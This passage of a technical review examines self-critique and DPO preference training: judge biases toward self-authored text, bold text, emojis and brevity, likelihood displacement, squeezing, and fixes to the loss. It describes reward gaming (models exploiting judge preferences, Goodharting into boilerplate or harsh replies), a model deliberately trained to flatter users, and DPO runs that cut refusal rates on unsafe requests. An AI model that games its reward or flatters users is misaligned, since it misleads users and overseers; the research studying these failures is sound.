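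Abliteration may explain much of the difference between the models, and an unaltered Qwen might be a much better critic. Abliteration barely changed the Llama-based models' scores on general tests, but Qwen's score on a test of everyday moral judgments fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, where guessing would give about 50%. The altered Qwen almost always output "no" when asked whether an action was wrong. It still identified most harmful situations in multiple-choice questions, so it had kept some of the knowledge but didn't use it in open-ended critiques.

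A small trial on flattery found a similar gap between a model's knowledge and its ability to spot faults. *Constitutional AI Beat Every Method I'd Tried*, a blog post, trained Qwen3-8B to agree with users too readily, then had it criticise and revise 50 of its own answers. Half of the prompts contained a factual claim by the user, and four of the answers to these improved while none got worse. In the other half, users asked for feedback on their writing or maths solutions, and no answers improved while two got worse. Its critiques flagged flattery in 60% of the feedback answers, while a 72-billion-parameter judge found it in only 12%.

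How often the model caught violations also depended on the written principle. It flagged 85% of violations of a rule about honest diplomacy, but none of a rule against changing its answer under pressure. With seven principles and 50 prompts, each rate is based on a handful of answers. The blogger suggests that the model can check a factual claim against what it knows, but has nothing similar to check against when it judges a poem. After this trial, the blogger switched to the 72-billion-parameter model as critic, so the project's later results are evidence about a strong outside critic, not about self-critique.

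A poor critique doesn't always produce a poor revision. Bai and colleagues found that their 52-billion-parameter model often made inaccurate or overstated criticisms, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than the drafts. The revision instruction is to remove harmful content, which a capable model can do even when the critique is wrong. When the researchers skipped the critique and asked for a revision directly, large models did almost as well, but smaller models did noticeably worse. A small model therefore depends more on its critiques, although it is more likely to get them wrong.

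### Whether a model can find errors in its own text

The same error can be harder for a model to correct when it appears in the model's own answer. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted identical errors into either a user's message or the model's own unfinished reply and let 14 open models continue. The blind spot is the share of the models' success on user errors that disappears when the errors are their own:

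$$\text{blind spot}=1-\frac{\text{accuracy after an error in the model's own text}}{\text{accuracy after the same error in the user's text}}$$

A model that recovers from 80% of user errors but only 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%, and the average across the models was 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often correct the error but didn't start to. Tsui traces this to their training data, because the typical answer in ordinary fine-tuning sets contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that mark a change of mind. Constitutional AI produces more data of this kind, because it drops the drafts and critiques and keeps only finished revisions.

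The 64.5% figure probably overstates the problem for a critique step. Tsui's models weren't told to check their work, whereas a critic is, and that instruction may have much the same effect as "Wait". More worryingly, Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected in maths and factual answers, and showed them to the same models as a user's text. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors. Moving a draft into a fresh prompt, as Chacón Menke and Phan did, may therefore recover only a small part of what a model misses.

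A second model can find different errors, although this evidence comes from software review. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. According to the logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all 30 pieces. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by another developer's model raised this to 56.7%. This was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may come from that model's ability rather than its independence. A cheaper outside model did no better than the original one.

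Giving the same model a fresh session made no significant difference in Song's data. But the records for the same-model reviews are weak. They contain no raw outputs, and Song excluded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files.

Weaker models sometimes correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger models do. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) treats detecting, locating and correcting an error as separate abilities. In its experiments, GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. The paper's hypothesis is that strong models avoid the easy errors, so the ones they do make are harder to fix. A weaker model may therefore make many errors that are easy to correct, but correcting them doesn't make it a good judge of a stronger model's work.

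### Does a judge favour its own writing?

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reported that language models rate their own texts higher than other texts that people consider equally good. The three models it tested could also distinguish their own texts from others more often than chance. When the researchers fine-tuned models to be better or worse at recognising their own texts, the models' preference for those texts rose or fell roughly linearly with this ability.

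Later work suggests that most of what was measured as self-preference is something else. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, looked at questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's. A judge that can't identify the right answer may vote for its own by chance, so they replaced the judge's answer with an equally bad one from another model and measured how much the judge's vote changed.

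On a test of general helpfulness, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own worse answers an average probability of 39.1%, only 6.8 percentage points more than it gave other models' bad answers. In the Qwen2.5 family, the difference was close to zero for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, 4.9 points at 7 billion and 11.9 points at 32 billion. Roytburg and colleagues attribute an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to uncertainty, but their abstract uses the same figure for a different quantity, so the exact share is unclear. These results make unreliable votes a bigger concern than favouritism for small models that judge themselves.

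Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the test. Ten recent models each chose sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list, and all ten then rated the sets without being told which model had chosen them. Seven gave their own choices higher average scores. The preference disappeared once the researchers left out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores and accounted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of each judge.

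The label alone brought a preference back. Judges gave sets labelled as their own an average of about 4.9 out of 7, and sets labelled as another model's about 4.5, regardless of their true source. This shift should largely cancel in a preference pair where both answers carry the same label. It matters more for a pipeline that keeps answers above a fixed score, or that compares a model's revision with an answer from elsewhere and tells the judge which is which.

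When one model writes both answers, as in self-rewarding training, the critic can't favour one for being its own, but it can still favour the one in a more familiar style. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) studied self-feedback across six model families and three tasks, including translation. As the models refined their texts, fluency improved, but the intended quality, such as translation accuracy, did not necessarily improve. The models tended to favour text in their own style. Larger models showed less of this bias, and outside feedback reduced it considerably.

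### Lists, bold text and emojis

Judges also reward features that have little to do with content. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) created pairs of answers that differed in only one stylistic feature. An unbiased judge would choose the version with the feature about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose it in 89.5% of pairs for bold text, 86.75% for emojis and 75.75% for lists. It also preferred links, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone.

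Existing preference data also suggest that critics reward style. In a large set of comparisons by GPT-4, the preferred answers averaged 325 words and the rejected ones 239. People also chose longer answers, but the difference was smaller, at 192 words against 160. Both GPT-4 and people favoured bold text and lists, but only GPT-4 favoured emojis.

This could be a problem for Zhang's pipeline, where GPT-4o judged answers from a model trained on rows of emojis. If GPT-4o shares GPT-4 Turbo's preference, it may have favoured the answer with more emojis whenever both were equally harmless. DPO would then have strengthened the habit that Zhang blames for the loops. Zhang didn't compare emojis in the chosen and rejected answers, so this is a guess, but counting them could check it.

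Zhang and colleagues then tested how little biased data a reward model needs to start preferring a particular format. They removed answers with that format from a preference dataset, then added a few pairs in which the chosen answer had the format and the rejected one was the same text without it. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct as a reward model on this data and measured how often it preferred the formatted version.

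| Share of biased pairs added | Preference for bold text | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The full dataset had 71,600 pairs before this removal, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs. With 200 test pairs per format, small differences in the table could be due to chance, but the largest ones could not.

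The researchers had such reward models rank a Llama model's own answers, then used DPO to train the Llama model on the best and worst ones. The trained model used more bold text and lists than before. The increase was smaller, but still present, with the reward model trained without added pairs. Iterative DPO, which samples and labels new answers in each round, increased the bias further.

These percentages don't carry over to a project that trains directly on its pairs. The few biased pairs affected the reward model, which then labelled every pair for DPO, so its preference could influence the whole training set. In Zhang's pipeline, GPT-4o served as the reward model, and its bias was present from the first label, without needing a contaminated 0.7% to introduce it.

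The judge's instructions can reduce the problem. UltraFeedback, another dataset with GPT-4 labels, showed weaker format preferences. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because GPT-4 scored specific qualities, such as truthfulness, instead of giving one overall verdict. They also trained a reward model with separate scores for quality and format, and penalised any link between the quality score and the amount of formatting. In the best version, the preference for bold text fell from 89.0% to 54.5%, with almost no loss of accuracy on other comparisons. DPO has no separate reward model to correct, but a corrected reward model could supply the preference labels it trains on.

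### How a judge's taste for brevity shortened a model's answers

*Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (Qian, 2026) traces a judge's preference for shorter answers from the labels into a trained model. "AI flavor" is the formulaic quality that Chinese readers notice in machine-written text, such as stock sentence frames and stacked formal connectives. A version of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, wrote eight answers to each of 32 prompts that asked for about 300 characters, and an outside model, GLM-5.3-Flash, judged them. The experiment shows how a judge's bias reaches a model that trains on its own samples, but it involves no self-critique.

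GLM judged each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and Qian kept the 307 of 382 pairs on which the two verdicts agreed. This removes labels that depend on position but keeps any consistent preference. The answers in each pair differed in length by at most 100 characters, yet GLM chose the shorter one in 68% of the agreed pairs.

A first DPO run on 89 pairs went well. GLM preferred the trained model's answers about 83% of the time, counting ties as half a win, and their repetition score fell from 0.114 to zero. A second run used 240 pairs and more training steps, and the median answer shrank to 75 characters. Qian reports two sets of lengths for the later runs.

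| Run | Training | Median length in the text | Median length in the results table | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | – | 237 | – |
| 1 | 89 pairs, DPO | – | 151 | 83% win rate |
| 2 | 240 pairs, DPO | 75 | 75 | Rejected as too short |
| 3 | 90 pairs of similar length, DPO | 170 | 121 | Rejected as too short |
| 4 | 240 pairs, DPO and SFT term at 0.3 | 246 | 173 | Rejected, style gains lost |
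| 5 | 240 pairs, DPO and SFT term at 0.1 | 213 | 156 | 77% win rate |

For the third run, the text gives a length of 170 characters and the table gives 121. The table's lengths come from identical generation settings on 32 prompts, according to its caption. The lengths in the text were probably measured under other settings, but Qian doesn't say so. The table is the safer basis for comparing runs, though both sets of lengths rank runs 2 to 5 in the same order.

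Before the third run, Qian tried balancing lengths across the whole dataset, which didn't help. He attributes this to DPO learning from each pair separately. Its loss compares two answers to the same prompt and contains no term for the dataset's averages. If the chosen answer is 40 characters shorter in two pairs and 80 characters longer in a third, the average lengths are equal, but two of the three comparisons still favour the shorter answer. A model that learns to prefer the shorter answer, whatever the difference in length, will get most of them right. Qian gives no figures for the balanced dataset, so it's hard to say how completely balancing failed.

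The third run used only pairs whose answers were within 30 characters of each other, and the model still wrote short answers. Even among these pairs, GLM chose the shorter answer 62% of the time. Qian also points out that colloquial Chinese tends to be brief. The judge was rewarding a colloquial style, and a model that learns this style will write less even if length never influences a label directly.

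The last two runs added an SFT term to the DPO loss. This term rewards the model for making each token of the chosen answers more probable, which pulls it towards copying those answers, including their normal length. Qian tried only two weights for the term. At 0.3, it restored much of the length but removed the improvement in style. At 0.1, the model kept its colloquial style, avoided the stock frames and almost never repeated itself.

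The repair looks less complete in the results table. The median answer length of 156 characters is a third below the base model's and hardly longer than in the first run, which had no SFT term. The same judge model labelled the training pairs and compared the finished models, so a bias towards brevity could have affected both steps. On test pairs with answers of similar length, the final model's win rate fell from 77% to 69%. The 69% figure is based on only 16 pairs, and Qian's human evaluations were too small to confirm that readers agree with the judge.

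In the blogger's sycophancy project, the 72-billion-parameter critic's revisions had a median length of 432 characters, compared with 368 for the originals. The blogger warns that both DPO and the judge may have rewarded the extra length.

### Bai and colleagues' fixes for harsh and boilerplate replies

Larger models and a separate preference model did not prevent this kind of failure at Anthropic. Bai and colleagues saw overtrained models give stock reassurance, and some models became overly harsh towards people who sent harmful prompts. They describe both faults as Goodharting, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it. Replies that condemn the request or comfort the user may score well for harmlessness, and further training makes them more common whether or not they suit the question.

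"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory or exaggerated replies, so the judge was told about a fault that the original wording didn't mention. It also drew from 16 principles when labelling pairs instead of using one throughout. This averages out quirks in the wording of any single principle, but not a preference that the judge shows under all of them.

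Their third change was to soften the labels. If the judge gives the chosen answer a probability q, the Bradley–Terry model fits that label best when the difference between the two scores is

$$r_w-r_l=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

A label of 95% sets a target difference of 2.9, while a label of 60% sets a target of only 0.4. An all-or-nothing label sets no finite target, so further training can always widen the difference. For the judge that reasoned step by step, limiting labels to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and the final limit of 40% to 60% helped more. Without a limit, the trained models gave more extreme replies.

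These fixes seem sensible, but the evidence for them is mostly the researchers' impression of the outputs. They don't report how often boilerplate appeared before and after each change. Softer labels can't correct a judge that consistently prefers the wrong answer, because they still give that answer the higher probability, only by a smaller margin.

### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

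Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) raise a broader objection to such corrections in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Features like length, confidence and flattery are correlated with one another and partly with quality. If developers stop a reward model from favouring one of them, training may exploit another.

They showed this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a reward model and GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. In some runs, they subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token in an answer. At the highest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its score on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Without the penalty, the same training left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels.

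The length penalty probably reduced accuracy by discouraging hedging. Caveats take up space, and reward models tend to favour confident answers, so a model trained to be brief drops its caveats first. The control runs show that the penalty caused the fall in accuracy, but not how much of the fall came from misplaced confidence and how much from brevity itself.

Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of answers, but Lamparth and colleagues prove that this check can't show how the correction will affect a trained model. They construct four cases that differ only in the reference model and give identical results on the fixed set, even when the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer. After training, one correction succeeds, another succeeds but strengthens a second bias, a third replaces one bias with another without improving the answers, and the fourth overcorrects and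 makes the answers worse. These differences appear only in what the trained models write. The researchers surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough evidence to rule out that it had replaced one bias with another.

Their training experiment used GRPO, not DPO, although their theory also covers DPO's implicit rewards. They recommend testing a correction with at least two reference models and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy in the outputs. Qian's fourth run, though closer to overcorrection than to substitution, shows why one measure is not enough. It restored much of the length but lost the improvement in style, so checking length alone could have missed the problem.

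## What the DPO loss does with two similar answers

Correct labels do not guarantee that DPO makes the chosen answer more probable. For a single pair, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\bigl[\nabla\ln\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\ln\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\bigr]$$

The factor βσ(−m) scales the update equally for both answers. Each step pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down, and both pushes change the same parameters. If the model processes the two answers in a similar way, the downward push also affects the chosen answer and can outweigh the upward push, making the chosen answer less likely. The loss still falls, because it depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities.

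Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured this effect in *Gradient-Gated DPO*. They trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's human preference data. The average log-probability fell by 11.90 for the chosen answers and by 26.35 for the rejected answers.

For one pair with exactly these shifts and β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are −1.19 and −2.635, which gives a margin of 1.445. The loss falls from 0.69 at the start to about 0.21, even though the chosen answer becomes about 150,000 times less probable.

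Lowering the rejected answer's probability is also the easier way to reduce the loss. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a reference model that gives the chosen answer a probability of 40% and the rejected answer 10%. Halving the rejected answer's probability to 5% widens the margin as much as doubling the chosen answer's to 80%. As the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, the loss approaches its minimum, whatever happens to the chosen answer.

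The fall also occurs on pairs outside the training set. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compared models before and after DPO on test data, and the most probable chosen and rejected answers became much less probable.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call likelihood displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Since DPO often improves general helpfulness, they think displacement is often benign in that setting, but their experiments on refusals had a much worse outcome.

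### Words that both answers share

Suppose a draft and its revision both begin with "I understand that you are worried". Each of these words has the same context in both answers, so the upward and downward pushes on its probability cancel exactly, and the model learns nothing about this opening from the pair.

Once two answers differ, any text they share later follows different contexts. If both end with "Have a great day", DPO makes this ending more probable after the text of the revision and less probable after the text of the draft. The model may treat these contexts as very similar, so the two updates partly cancel. Small differences between the contexts then determine whether the sign-off becomes more or less common. Two samples from the same model create the same problem, since they often share a structure and a closing line.

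The strength of each push also depends on the token's probability p, because the gradient of the token's log-probability with respect to its own score is 1 − p. This gradient is 0.01 at a probability of 99% and 0.5 at 50%, so upward pushes weaken as they raise the probability and downward pushes strengthen as they lower it. A shared token that the model almost always predicts correctly is therefore stable at first, but once its probability following the rejected text starts to fall, each further downward push is stronger.

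Meta had a problem of this kind with Llama 3. Its chat format uses special tokens to mark the start and end of each message, so these tokens appear in both answers of every pair. When the DPO loss included them, Meta's researchers saw models repeat themselves at the end of an answer or stop abruptly. The researchers masked the tokens in both answers, which leaves them in the text but removes them from the loss.

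Meta's researchers hypothesise that training has to both raise and lower the probability of tokens common to both answers. This is consistent with the gradient, since a net downward push on the end token would make a model keep writing after its last sentence, and a net upward push would make it stop too soon.

Zhang also saw repetition at the end of answers in Llama 3-8B, but Meta's evidence comes from pairs that human annotators ranked, not from self-critique. Also, masking special tokens would leave the words of a sign-off in the loss.

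### How preferring "Sure" to "Yes" can produce "No"

Razin and colleagues reduced the problem to single-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They briefly fine-tuned each model to give the preferred word, then trained it with DPO on one prompt.

When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and the words that gained probability included "No" and "Never". When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose. Other falls were harmless. For example, when Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes".

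A model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called the hidden embedding, and stores another list for each token in its vocabulary. To score a possible next token, it multiplies the hidden embedding by that token's list, entry by entry, and adds up the results. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's list minus the rejected token's list.

In this invented example, each list has two numbers, and the first stands for agreement. Subtracting the list for "Yes" from the list for "Sure" gives (−0.2, 0.2). A step in that direction changes the scores as follows.

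| Word | List | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure" (chosen) | (1.0, 0.2) | −0.16 |
| "Yes" (rejected) | (1.2, 0.0) | −0.24 |
| "No" | (−1.0, 0.0) | +0.20 |

"Sure" gains on "Yes", as the loss requires, but both fall and "No" rises. Both words express agreement, "Yes" slightly more strongly, so subtracting "Yes" from "Sure" leaves a direction that points away from agreement. Training also adjusts the tokens' own lists, which raises the score of "Sure". Displacement occurs when the effect in the table outweighs this increase.

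For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position of the chosen answer, and H_l the same sum for the rejected one:

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

The first term is large when the two sums point in the same direction. If H_w has length 10, H_l has length 12 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.95, the score is 114 − 100 = 14. If the cosine is 0.3, the score is 36 − 100 = −64. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability.

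The researchers tested this on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, training models separately on groups with low, medium and high scores. In every model, groups with higher scores showed more displacement. Chosen answers became more probable in the lowest-scoring groups and much less probable in the highest-scoring ones.

Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement. A draft and a revision that share many words therefore don't always cause it, and developers have to compute the CHES score with their own model to find out which pairs are likely to. Scores also tend to be higher when the rejected answer is long, which could matter for self-critique, where a short refusal often replaces a long harmful draft.

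Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment resembles Zhang's preference stage. They took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and sampled two answers to each prompt. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and they treated refusals as preferred over non-refusals. If both answers were of the same type, a reward model chose between them. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals.

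After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates fell by similar amounts on test prompts. The models had trained only to refuse, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the result. Choosing the winner at random when both answers were of the same type made little difference.

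Zhang's final model complied with fewer harmful requests than the baseline, so if the same failure occurred, it did not outweigh the gains from training. But Zhang did not score fine-tuning on revisions and DPO separately, so DPO could still have undone part of a larger gain from the fine-tuning.

Removing similar pairs stopped DPO from lowering refusal rates in Razin and colleagues' experiment. When they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, DPO raised the rates. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but the rates fell again when they kept more. In a set of 5,000 pairs, keeping 5% to 15% would leave 250 to 750. By comparison, Zhang's own filter removed only 3% of pairs.

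### The squeezing effect, step by step

When chosen, rejected and unrelated answers all become less probable, other outputs must become more probable. Ren and Sutherland found that much of the probability goes to whatever was already most likely. They call this the squeezing effect and derive it from softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities.

Softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. Suppose a training step pushes down one rejected token, l, with strength s. If p_i is the current probability of token i, the scores z change by

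$$\Delta z_l=-s\,(1-p_l),\qquad \Delta z_i=+s\,p_i\quad\text{for every other token } i$$

The rejected token's score falls, and every other token's score rises in proportion to the probability that token already has. The table shows the effect of this update on four invented options for the first word of a reply, using s = 1, which is larger than a normal training step.

| First word | Before | After pushing down "Sure" | After pushing down "I" |
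|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 70% | 80.3% | 59.5% |
| "Sorry" | 20% | 13.9% | 28.0% |
| "That" | 9% | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| "Sure" | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

In the middle case, the score of "I" rises by 0.70, which multiplies its exponential by 2.01. The factors for "Sorry", "That" and "Sure" are 1.22, 1.09 and 0.37. The sum of the exponentials grows by a factor of 1.76, so only words with a larger factor gain probability. "I" gains ten percentage points. "Sure" had less than one to lose, and most of the gain comes from "Sorry" and "That", which the step did not target.

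When the step lowers the probability of "I" instead, the other three words all become more likely. The effect is therefore strongest when the rejected token is already unlikely and the model strongly favours another token.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) gives the intuitive explanation that a model can make a token less probable by lowering its score or by raising the scores of its competitors. Raising the highest-scoring competitor has the largest effect on the sum of exponentiated scores, because exponentials grow faster at higher values.

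Ren and Sutherland prove that the rejected option always loses probability and that the most likely of the other options always gains it. They also simulated a classifier with 50 options. Pushing down an option with a probability of about 0.001% raised the most likely option and lowered nearly all the others, including three that had been fairly likely. Pushing down the most likely option instead raised those three and hardly changed the rest.

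The researchers then ran DPO on small Pythia and Qwen models. The chosen answers, the rejected answers, rephrased versions of both and unrelated answers all became less probable. To find where the probability had gone, the researchers recorded the probability of the model's most probable token at every position in each chosen answer. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs, or passes through the data. The log-probability of the chosen answers had risen more slowly during supervised fine-tuning, from −130 to −90.

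More supervised fine-tuning before DPO made the probabilities of the other answers fall faster. Fine-tuning concentrates the model's predictions and makes many rejected answers less likely, and both changes strengthen squeezing. A pipeline that trains for many epochs on revisions before DPO could therefore make squeezing worse.

Ren and Sutherland suggest that squeezing makes a model more likely to repeat phrases, because the model's most probable tokens need not form a good answer. If the most probable continuation after a refusal is already a sign-off, squeezing would make the sign-off even more likely. These experiments tracked probabilities and did not measure how often loops occurred, so the link to loops like Zhang's is plausible but untested.

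The table also leaves out the upward push on the chosen answer. If "Sorry" is the chosen word and "Sure" the rejected one in the same context, the terms in p_i cancel, so the score of "Sorry" rises by one point, the score of "Sure" falls by one, and the others stay the same. The probability of "Sorry" then rises to 41% and that of "I" falls to 52%, which is the opposite of squeezing.

Ren accepts this objection and concludes that a single step can't explain why squeezing persists in DPO. It persists partly because the contexts match only up to the first difference between the two answers. After that, the downward push acts on words that follow the rejected text, where no equal upward push cancels it. Similar contexts should therefore limit squeezing, but they also raise the CHES score and the risk of displacement.

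### Fresh samples, drafts and revisions

On-policy data should weaken the squeezing effect. A model gives its own samples a relatively high probability, so lowering it resembles the last column of the table more than the middle one. Ren and Sutherland offer this as one reason DPO often works better with on-policy data, but they tested it only in the 50-option simulation. They left on-policy DPO in language models to future work because the answers change with each generation and are hard to track.

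Any such protection also fades during training. A rejected sample is likely at first, but DPO makes it less likely with every step. After several epochs on a fixed set of pairs, DPO is lowering the probability of answers that the model already hardly ever writes.

On-policy samples do not prevent likelihood displacement either. Razin and colleagues trained models on on-policy pairs, and the models refused much less often afterwards. Two refusals from the same model can be so similar that DPO has little to separate them by. Training on the study's comparison set, which had human-labelled answers from a range of models, caused neither displacement nor a fall in refusals. A project that samples both answers from its own model may therefore reduce squeezing but end up with more similar pairs.

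When a pair consists of a draft and its revision, the draft is probably a likely answer to the bare prompt, while the revision is off-policy and may be quite improbable given that prompt. If DPO started from the model that wrote both, the rejected answer (the draft) would be the likely one, so squeezing should be mild at first.

Supervised fine-tuning on revisions makes revised answers more likely and the old style of draft less likely, and it concentrates the model's predictions. A draft that was on-policy when the model wrote it may therefore be unlikely by the time DPO lowers its probability further. This reasoning follows from Ren and Sutherland's results, but they did not test drafts and revisions. A project could check it by computing the log-probabilities of the draft and the revision under the bare prompt before and after fine-tuning.

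Hugging Face's Constitutional AI run fits this account, since the drafts came from a different version of Mistral and there was strong displacement in the log. But the log mixes two datasets, so we can't confirm the cause from it. In Zhang's 2026 run, the chosen answers became more probable on average, so self-generated data does not always lead to displacement.

### Changes to the loss

Mouiche and Bahi compared several remedies on Pythia-410M. The table shows the change in log-probability relative to the model before DPO, and the margin is not multiplied by β.

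| Method | Margin | Chosen answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| SFT on both answers, then DPO | 8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, whole answer | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, least likely tokens | 8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

DPO-Shift reduces the weight of the rejected answer by the same factor for every pair. IPO sets a finite target for the margin between the chosen and rejected answers, and Cal-DPO pulls the implicit rewards towards fixed values. In one comparison, DPO and DPO-Shift reached the largest margins, but they also made the chosen answers much less probable and suppressed unrelated answers the most. A growing margin is therefore poor evidence that training is going well. The comparison doesn't include loop rates, and it used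 a model about a twentieth the size of Llama 3-8B.

**An SFT term** is the simplest addition, and Meta used one for Llama 3 with a weight of 0.2. The combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\,\bigl[\ln\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\bigr]$$

Meta added a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) term to the DPO loss to keep the chosen answers from becoming less probable and to preserve the desired format. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, an SFT term prevented the fall in refusals that DPO alone caused, but removing pairs of similar answers raised the refusal rate more.

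The weight α on the SFT term is hard to set. Cho and colleagues show that the coefficient of the total upward push on the chosen answer is βσ(−m) + α. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.2, the SFT part is four times the DPO part at the start and about ten times when the margin m reaches 1.445. The SFT term keeps pushing after DPO has separated the answers, which can pull the model away from the reference model and cause overfitting. In their calculated example, weights of 0.01 and 0.1 did not fix DPO's flaw, 1 worked well, and 10 moved the model too far.

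These weights don't transfer directly between projects. Some training code averages the SFT term over an answer's tokens instead of summing it, which makes the same α much weaker for long answers. Qian's runs on Qwen3-0.6B were also sensitive to the weight.

Adding an SFT term to the DPO loss causes another problem when the training data is self-generated. If both answers share an ending, DPO raises its probability in the chosen answer and lowers it in the rejected one, so the two effects partly cancel. The SFT term only raises it. If the chosen answers contain a stock sign-off, the SFT term therefore trains the model to write it, just as fine-tuning on revisions does. The term can keep a good chosen answer from becoming less likely, but it also preserves the faults of a bad one.

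**DPO-Positive** acts only when the chosen answer becomes less probable than it was under the reference model. It subtracts a penalty from the margin before computing the loss:

$$m_{\text{pos}}=m-\lambda\,\max\bigl(0,\,-\hat r(y_w)\bigr)$$

For the pair with the Pythia shifts, the chosen answer's implicit reward is −1.19. With λ = 1, the penalty reduces the margin from 1.445 to 0.255 and raises the loss from 0.21 to 0.57, which is still below its starting value of 0.69. A large enough fall in the rejected answer's probability can offset the penalty, which is Cho and colleagues' main criticism. A larger λ makes this harder but doesn't rule it out. Cho and colleagues were proposing a rival method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

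**Bounded-DPO**, their alternative, limits how much the loss can gain from the rejected answer. It replaces that answer's probability in the loss with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l\mid x)=\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$$

The reference model is frozen, so its part of the mixture never shrinks. With λ = 0.5, the mixture can't fall below half of the reference probability, even if the model's own probability of the rejected answer drops to zero. Lowering that probability can therefore add at most β ln 2 to the margin, or about 0.07 for β = 0.1. Any further gain has to come from raising the probability of the chosen answer.

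The margin starts at zero, so if the loss never rises, the margin never becomes negative. The chosen answer's probability can then fall by no more than the mixture's can, so with λ = 0.5 it keeps at least half of its original value. Cho and colleagues prove this guarantee for a single pair and a loss that falls at every step. It doesn't carry over directly to real training, which uses thousands of pairs and noisy steps, but they report better results than with the existing methods.

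**Gate-DPO** weakens the push on a rejected answer once that answer has become unlikely. Mouiche and Bahi multiply its implicit reward by a gate between 0 and 1:

$$g=\sigma\bigl(50\,(\bar p-0.10)\bigr)$$

Here p̄ is the geometric mean of the rejected answer's token probabilities. The gate is almost fully open when p̄ is 0.30, falls to 0.5 when p̄ is 0.10, and is about 0.08 when p̄ is 0.05. A second version uses the tenth-percentile token probability instead, so a few very unlikely tokens can trigger it. The gate also keeps the margin in the loss smaller, so the chosen answer keeps getting a strong upward push.

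With a gate, chosen answers became more probable in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets, but some models need the gate more than others. Ordinary DPO on Anthropic's data lowered the chosen answers' log-probability by 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B but by 0.06 in LLaMA-7B, so model size alone doesn't predict displacement. The best threshold also depends on the model and the data.

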